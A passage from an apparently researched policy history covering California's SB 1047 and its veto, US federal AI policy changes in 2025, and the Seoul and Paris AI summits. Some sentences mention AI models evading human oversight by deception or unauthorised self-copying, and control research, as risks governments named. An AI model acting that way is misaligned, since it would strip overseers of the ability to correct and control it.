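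Wiener had already changed the bill in June. An earlier version let developers claim an exemption by certifying, before training, that a model would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody could test a model that did not exist yet, and the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The largest changes came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, listed them for the group in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

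| Before August | Final text | Whose objection it met |
|---|---|---|
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Opponents who warned of prison |
| A new Frontier Model Division oversaw developers | An existing agency took over its main tasks, under the board | Anthropic, and others worried about bureaucracy |
| Civil penalties for any violation | Civil penalties on developers only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, and others worried about premature enforcement |
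| "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law | Critics who said nobody could give such an assurance |
| Fine-tuners covered by computation alone | Fine-tuners exempt below $10 million | Open-source developers |
| Developers and cloud firms had to publish uniform prices | No such rule | Start-ups and larger companies |

MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the amendments' main effect as moving liability from before a harmful event to after it. Some amendments tightened the bill by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and audits with sensitive parts removed, rather than only send them to the state, and by letting the agency write binding rules for auditors.

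Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the company's proposals and the original. Wiener had not accepted its objections to identity checks by cloud companies, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that the company thought could be abused. The company also still worried that the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said the company was not certain.

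The concessions won over almost nobody else. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but said "substantial problems" remained. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters, who he thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. A cleaner draft in February would have given opponents less to quote, although groups that rejected any state law on the subject would probably have opposed it too.

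### The votes and the two coalitions

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, but published accounts of the vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists seven ayes and seven noes that members added afterwards, which makes 48 to 16. Wiener's announcement, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, although the bill had become weaker over the summer.

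Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. In practice the governor's decision was final, because California's legislature has not overridden a veto since about 1980.

Hinton, Bengio and the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders backed the bill. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have been subject to it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women sent letters of support, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement. Altruists had started the campaign, but unions and celebrities had their own reasons to want limits on AI companies.

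The opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, while OpenAI wanted federal regulation and complained of legal uncertainty. The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill. LeCun worked for Meta, but many academics objected because their research depends on open models.

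Democrats in Congress were the bill's most politically damaging opponents. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Several other California members also opposed it, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Ro Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in Sacramento, so opposition from within the party gave the governor a way to reject the bill without siding with Republicans.

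### Prison, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator and other opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their models. This was misleading even before August. Perjury in California means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, so an honest developer who misjudged a risk would not have committed it. The final text removed the perjury clause. Existing law on false filings still applied, so an executive who knowingly lied to the attorney general could have faced prosecution, as in any other industry.

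Despite claims that the bill covered start-ups, its $100 million threshold would have excluded most of them. Some AI start-ups raise billions and could have crossed it, but a company that spends $100 million on computing power for one model can afford a safety plan. A better argument was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly. Many small companies build on models that Meta gives away, and if the law made Meta stop releasing its largest models, those companies would lose models they could not afford to make themselves.

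Many critics predicted that the bill would end open models. They feared it would require a "kill switch" that developers could not use on downloaded copies. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described the duty as applying to models that companies "directly control".

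Open developers had more reason to worry about the duty to consider what other people might do to their models. The committee's staff also had doubts about this duty, citing leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI's own guidance that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens starts to change a model's behaviour. That is about one part in 65 million. If so little training can alter a model, other people may be able to remove its safeguards once it is published, and a developer would struggle to show that releasing a very dangerous model was reasonable. The bill might therefore have stopped some future open releases, though supporters would say those releases should be stopped.

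The August draft also left a gap in the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded the cheap modifications that outsiders were most likely to make. Legislators probably did not intend this. A developer whose original release had materially enabled harm from a modified copy might still have been liable, but a court would have had to decide.

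### Was the bill light?

Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, called the bill a "light touch" measure that would turn the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. According to LAist, Wiener was referring to the safety-testing promises the companies had made to Biden and to foreign governments. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", and Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, considered compliance feasible.

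The bill would have added little to large developers' costs. They already tested their models, and a few more lawyers and auditors would be a small expense next to a $100 million training run. But the bill had much more legal force than the companies' 2023 promises. Neither those promises nor Biden's executive order included annual outside audits, penalties tied to computing costs, or a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

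The bill also left important terms undefined. It did not say how likely a catastrophe had to be before the risk became unreasonable. Courts apply such standards to doctors and car makers by drawing on established practice and past accidents, but AI developers had little of either. Wiener's description fit the bill's paperwork requirements better than its ban on release.

### Two polls with opposite results

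Wiener's office also said that polls had repeatedly found overwhelming public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, had surveyed Californians three times in July and August. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll, which found more opposition than support.

| Pollster | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
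| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Companies must test advanced AI for safety, and are liable if it causes catastrophic harm and they failed to take appropriate precautions | 59% in July, 70% in late August | 20% in July, 13% in late August |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency decides how companies may develop AI models; small start-ups risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobey bureaucrats; some say companies and jobs would leave | 28% | 46% |

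Support in the institute's last poll and the Chamber's differed by 42 percentage points, probably mostly because of the wording. The institute's question named the benefits and left out the costs, and few people would object to safety tests for dangerous products. The Chamber's question was much less accurate. The bill allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, but only for companies whose models had cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune, and the final text allowed them only after harm or an imminent threat.

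The results suggest that most Californians had no settled view of SB 1047 and reacted to the description they had just read. They liked the idea of safety testing but not of bureaucrats fining small businesses. Such support gives a governor little reason to fear vetoing a bill, because voters who first hear of it from a pollster are unlikely to punish him.

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and computation rather than by their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security".

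The bill used a model's size to decide whether its developer had to test what it could do and whether it was dangerous. If the tests showed no unreasonable danger, the developer could release the model. Regulators in other fields also use size this way, inspecting large dams more than garden ponds even though a pond can be dangerous. Size was also a sensible guide to where new dangers would appear first, because the largest models generally gained new abilities before smaller ones did. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more of them, which would have burdened start-ups, as opponents said they feared.

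The bill already dealt with part of the problem. The state agency could lower the computation threshold as evidence came in, and employees could report a dangerous model of any size. But Newsom's objection to the cost threshold had merit. Computing power gets cheaper, and once 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, a developer could train a model of that size without coming under the law. The committee's staff noted this in June and wrote that the legislature might have to change the figure.

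Training computation was also becoming a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after it receives a question. That extra computation would not have counted toward the bill's threshold. This was a good reason to revise the bill's test, but a weaker reason to have no law.

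Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar case against the EU's duties for model developers. Regulating AI by its use works well for hiring software or medical devices, but badly for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that person would not be using it in a setting regulators had classified as high-risk. The bill also would have required one plan for the whole model rather than a separate standard for each function, so basic uses such as drafting emails would not have added requirements.

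Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, and Biden's officials had called the same figure provisional. Newsom cited the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of work informed by evidence. But the bill already required California's auditor regulations and safety guidance to be consistent with the institute's, and its mandatory tests would have produced more of the evidence he wanted. Relying on the institute also meant assuming that Washington would continue its work, although an election five weeks later could change who ran it.

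Newsom rejected the opponents' broadest arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in national security risks. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. The newsletter thezvi, whose writer supported the bill, replied to the veto message passage by passage and argued that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. In a statement released by Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety.

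### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain his veto. He objected to SB 1047's size test, yet in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener that also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 followed the advice of experts Newsom had convened, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that size was never his main concern. SB 53 required companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom probably objected more to the parts of SB 1047 that could have delayed or prevented a product's release.

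Newsom's remarks before the veto support this reading. At a Salesforce conference in mid-September, he said he was worried about the bill's outsized impact and its chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. He did not mention open source in his veto message, but he began his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor could sincerely want to protect an important industry without being persuaded by lobbyists.

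Companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom in letters that are public, but the evidence that they changed his mind is weaker. OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged him to leave the subject to Washington, and he rejected that argument. In the month before the veto, he had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted. Lobbying probably mattered more in the months before his decision, when it helped make the bill controversial enough for a Democratic governor to reject.

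There is better evidence that Newsom responded to pressure from his own party. House Democrats wrote to him on 15 August, and Pelosi's statement made it easier for other Democrats to oppose a bill that most of their colleagues in Sacramento had backed. Newsom's wording also resembles theirs. Lofgren had complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. Newsom praised other bills for addressing misinformation, deepfakes and disruption to the workforce, and wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks". He may not have taken the argument from Lofgren, since many critics were making it that summer.

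Of the explanations for Newsom's veto, presidential ambition has the least evidence. Many people expected him to run in 2028, and a candidate would want money from Silicon Valley. But ambition could also have led him to sign the bill, to please voters who told pollsters they wanted AI companies held responsible. No public record shows that he considered a campaign when he vetoed the bill.

Most likely, Newsom wanted some regulation of frontier models but feared that this bill would hurt an industry important to his state, and he saw that opposition from leading Democrats had made a veto politically safe. Effective altruists had helped the bill win large majorities in both chambers, but they had no comparable influence over the governor.

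## What the US government revoked and what it kept, January to July 2025

The federal work on AI risk that Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047 would continue only if the next president wanted it. Donald Trump had signalled soon after Biden signed the 2023 order that he would end it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in two sentences of its July 2024 platform. It called the order "dangerous", said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

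The platform did not mention any of the dangers covered in the order's section on frontier models. Its phrase about left-wing ideas probably referred to the order's passages on civil rights and bias. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a narrower objection in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He said the White House should not have tried to make "AI laws by executive decree".

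### Two orders in one week

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order was 59th on the list. The document's opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy but does not mention AI.

Three days later Trump signed a separate order on AI, number 14179, which people often wrongly credit with revoking Biden's order. An entry by the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, gives order 14179 the wrong date and the wrong effect. Trump also misattributed the revocation in a later order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" the order of 23 January. The wording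 of order 14179 is itself confusing. Its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but a later section refers to Biden's order as already revoked.

In his order of 23 January, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order. They had to identify any actions that might conflict with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The same three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

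Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, called the new order a placeholder. He told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the first order.

### What revocation could undo

The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) explains that a new president can have agencies withdraw guidance almost as fast as he can revoke an executive order. A final regulation has the force of law and is harder to remove. The agency must normally announce the repeal, take public comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. Regulations that are proposed but not yet final lack this protection, and new presidents usually freeze them.

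Orders on contested subjects therefore tend to last only as long as the same party holds the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed the policy within weeks of taking office. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months.

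Revoking the order did not undo the work agencies had already done under it. In *AI tug-of-war*, the law firm Baker McKenzie counted 150 requirements that the order had placed on more than 50 agencies and other government bodies, and the agencies had met most of them. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concluded that the repeal had little substantive effect.

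That describes the reports and voluntary guidance accurately, but it is less accurate for the few measures aimed at companies, which took longer because they needed regulations. Weeks before the inauguration, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) identified the reporting requirements for developers as one of the two parts most at risk under Trump. The number of completed tasks made the order look more durable than it was, because the unfinished ones included its only new duties for AI developers.

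| Work under the 2023 order | Status on 20 January 2025 | Status by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | Proposed regulation | Frozen, not final |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposed regulation | Frozen, not final |
| NIST guidance on AI risks | Published, voluntary | Still available, but the White House wanted its main framework revised |
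| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Replaced in April |
| Pilot scheme giving researchers computing power | Running | Still running |

More of the rules for agencies' own use of AI survived than observers expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation had judged the rules especially vulnerable in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, because they restricted AI that affected people's rights or safety, and Trump's officials disliked that framing. The White House budget office replaced the rules in April 2025. It dropped the rights and safety categories but still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and test "high-impact" systems before using them.

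Trump also kept two orders that Biden had signed in his last week in office. One set up research on designing secure AI systems and using AI for cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*. The other was meant to speed up the building of data centres. According to Counsel Stack, Trump kept it until 23 July, then replaced it with his own order on the subject.

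### The duty to report large training runs

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline for starting to collect reports, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were building frontier models. It did not propose a permanent system until September, in a notice published by the Federal Register (2024). The system would have worked like this:

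1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster above the order's threshold would do the same.
2. The bureau would send questions on the subjects that the order had listed. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up.
3. For the next seven quarters, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that.

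The bureau specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, so officials had to justify its questions, including whether a model could copy itself, by the needs of the defence industry. They argued that the armed forces could not rely on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could sabotage, and that the government had to prepare for adversaries who used AI to make weapons.

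Critics, including the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, said this stretched the law. The foundation argued that the act was for emergencies and that the bureau should not use it in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the objection was politically reasonable but legally weak. Congress had defined "national defense" to include energy and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the act for such purposes, once to supply California with natural gas. Bullock conceded that the bureau had previously used this power mainly for one-off surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, and that continuous reporting was new.

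The companies did not fight the proposal the way they had fought SB 1047. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and more time to answer. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it.

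The comment period closed on 11 October, and Biden's officials did not publish a final rule in the 101 days they had left. On 20 January Trump revoked the order that had called for the rule and froze all pending regulations. Commerce was no longer instructed to demand the reports, but it still had the legal power to do so under the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that Trump left in place.

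Nobody seems to have withdrawn the proposal. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reproduces Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025, which still listed it among rules at the final stage eight months after the revocation. The January 2024 survey therefore gave the government more information than the permanent system ever did. The timing was also unlucky, because the bureau believed in September 2024 that its threshold was above all or virtually all models in use, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 five months later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took several times 10²⁶ operations to train.

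Finishing the reporting rule might not have saved it. The same bureau completed another regulation in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and model weights to most of the world. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury later advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions against it. A final reporting rule might have ended up the same way, with companies unsure whether to comply and the government ignoring the reports they sent. But the new administration would have had to give public reasons for repealing it.

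### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because it did not depend on Biden's order. The Commerce Department had created it under its own long-standing powers, as the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out. The nonprofit and a technology trade group had also led a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Members of both parties sponsored bills, but Congress passed none before the election.

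Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February. The administration did not take the institute's staff to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance spoke against "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) then reported that the institute was a target in the mass firing of probationary employees, the recent hires whom agencies can dismiss most easily. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was barely a year old. The post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, on a forum for effective altruists, repeated a figure of 497 jobs. That was the number of jobs staff expected to lose across all of NIST, not a count of AI safety researchers dismissed.

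The threatened cuts seemed inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier (Fortune, 2025). The firings were part of a drive across the federal government that hurt new offices regardless of what they worked on.

The clearest evidence of a deliberate change of direction came in March, when Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to the outside researchers who worked with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias, and dropped its earlier interest in tools for tracing where content comes from. These changes closely followed the language of Trump's January order.

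On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and in it Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A NIST presentation (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI would also evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

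Supporters of the institute disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

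MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the testing. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute almost the same role as a primary point of contact. Carvao's point applies to what officials might do with the test results. An office whose stated purpose includes promoting American AI may hesitate to publish bad results about an American model, and it had no power to act on them under either name.

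### Ten thousand comments

The White House invited the public to comment on its action plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 submissions by the mid-March deadline. In its submission, OpenAI asked the government to give developers relief from state laws, protect their freedom to train on copyrighted works, and help them build data centres faster.

Anthropic wrote that extremely capable systems could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to keep and strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, went much further, calling for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, compulsory off-switches for advanced AI, and mandatory reporting of security incidents.

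| Request | Who made it | What the July plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | Steering some federal money away from states with burdensome rules |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic | Evaluations by CAISI, in partnership with developers |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Better enforcement, including checks on where chips are |
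| Faster building of power plants and data centres | OpenAI and Anthropic | A large part of the plan |
| Moratorium on systems that might escape control | Future of Life Institute | Nothing |

The groups that got most of what they wanted had asked for things that could be presented as helping the US compete with China. But the White House may have reached the same positions without reading any of the comments.

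### The action plan of July 2025

Trump's advisers published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. They mainly argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so the government should remove whatever slowed American companies down. They recommended faster permits for data centres and a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. They also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) carried out another recommendation that September by asking businesses and the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.

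The same document includes several subjects that altruists had spent years funding. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this is a problem for uses in defence where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and on controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. Biden's officials made nearly the same argument for their reporting rule the year before, saying that the armed forces could not depend on models nobody understood.

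The plan was firmer on biosecurity. It proposed that federally funded scientific institutions be required to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and checked their customers, and it called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. Trump's advisers were proposing to strengthen a screening scheme that had begun under Biden's revoked order, though the requirements would apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers, not AI developers.

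Reactions to the AI Action Plan did not split neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. The newsletter thezvi, which had supported SB 1047, criticized the talk of a race but called most of the concrete proposals good. Anthropic praised the plans for testing and infrastructure, and argued that the government should also require developers to disclose their safety practices. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the White House of writing policy for technology and oil companies.

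It was also unclear whether the research would be funded. The plan gave the National Science Foundation a part in the interpretability programme, but in May the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. Only Congress could settle the budget, and the plan's recommendation to "prioritize" research did not commit any money to it.

The administration's case for speed barely applied to the reporting duty, since an American laboratory would not have lost its lead over China by spending two months of one employee's time on reporting. The plan called for the government to understand the most powerful models, but it let companies decide whether CAISI could test them and did not restore the duty to report large training runs.

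## Summits and safety institutes turn to innovation and security, 2024 to 2026

Governments outside the United States also changed direction. After Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, other governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host set its own agenda, and safety took up less of the agenda at each summit.

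### The promises made in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, did not endorse the Seoul one.

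Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, whether through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the leaders' statement in Paris contained none.

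Sixteen companies made separate promises, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measured severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This went further than Biden's executive order, which had the force of law, but the Seoul promises were voluntary.

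### What the companies did with them

Four more companies joined later, making twenty. The Paris deadline had some effect, since more than half of the frameworks counted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dated from 2025. But in February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

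By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's index of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices. Only eight of the twenty had published conditions for halting the development of a model, which was the most demanding of the Seoul promises.

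The published frameworks were also vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several judged their own risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry.

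These scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants stronger risk management, and they compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of accidents to learn from. But the companies had promised in Seoul to state their limits in advance, and a framework that leaves those limits to later judgement does not keep that promise.

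Some companies also weakened their frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' frameworks still had "weak teeth".

Legislators gave the frameworks some force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to regulators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations will be harder to prove when a framework is vague.

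### Vance in Paris

The ministers in Seoul had welcomed an interim scientific report on AI risks and asked for a final version before the Paris summit. The first *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out on 29 January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed to the report, which covered misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of advanced AI.

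The report had little visible effect on the summit it was meant to inform. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment to France and to discuss public benefits, jobs and energy use. In their *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, leaders praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A host on the American broadcaster NPR, introducing a news report by Shivaram (2025), said the summit was becoming "less and less about safety".

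US Vice President JD Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He began by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he thought that conferences on new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse".

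Vance mainly argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks (VOA, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, 2025). He also made a version of the regulatory capture argument, warning that established companies could use rules to freeze out competitors. He promised a level playing field for "Big Tech, 'little tech,' and all other developers" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). "Little tech" was Andreessen and Horowitz's name for start-ups. Vance also said the United States would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship, and he accused hostile foreign powers of using AI to rewrite history and watch their citizens.

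Vance was mostly attacking European regulation, which did exist, and Macron defended the need for rules at the same summit. But no summit declaration had regulated anybody, and Vance did not explain why the risks that ministers had described in Seoul were small enough to ignore. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers should not need approval before trying something new.

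### Two refusals with different reasons

Sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill wrote that Washington gave no immediate reason. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that American officials had questioned the words "sustainable and inclusive", which would fit the administration's hostility to climate and diversity policies.

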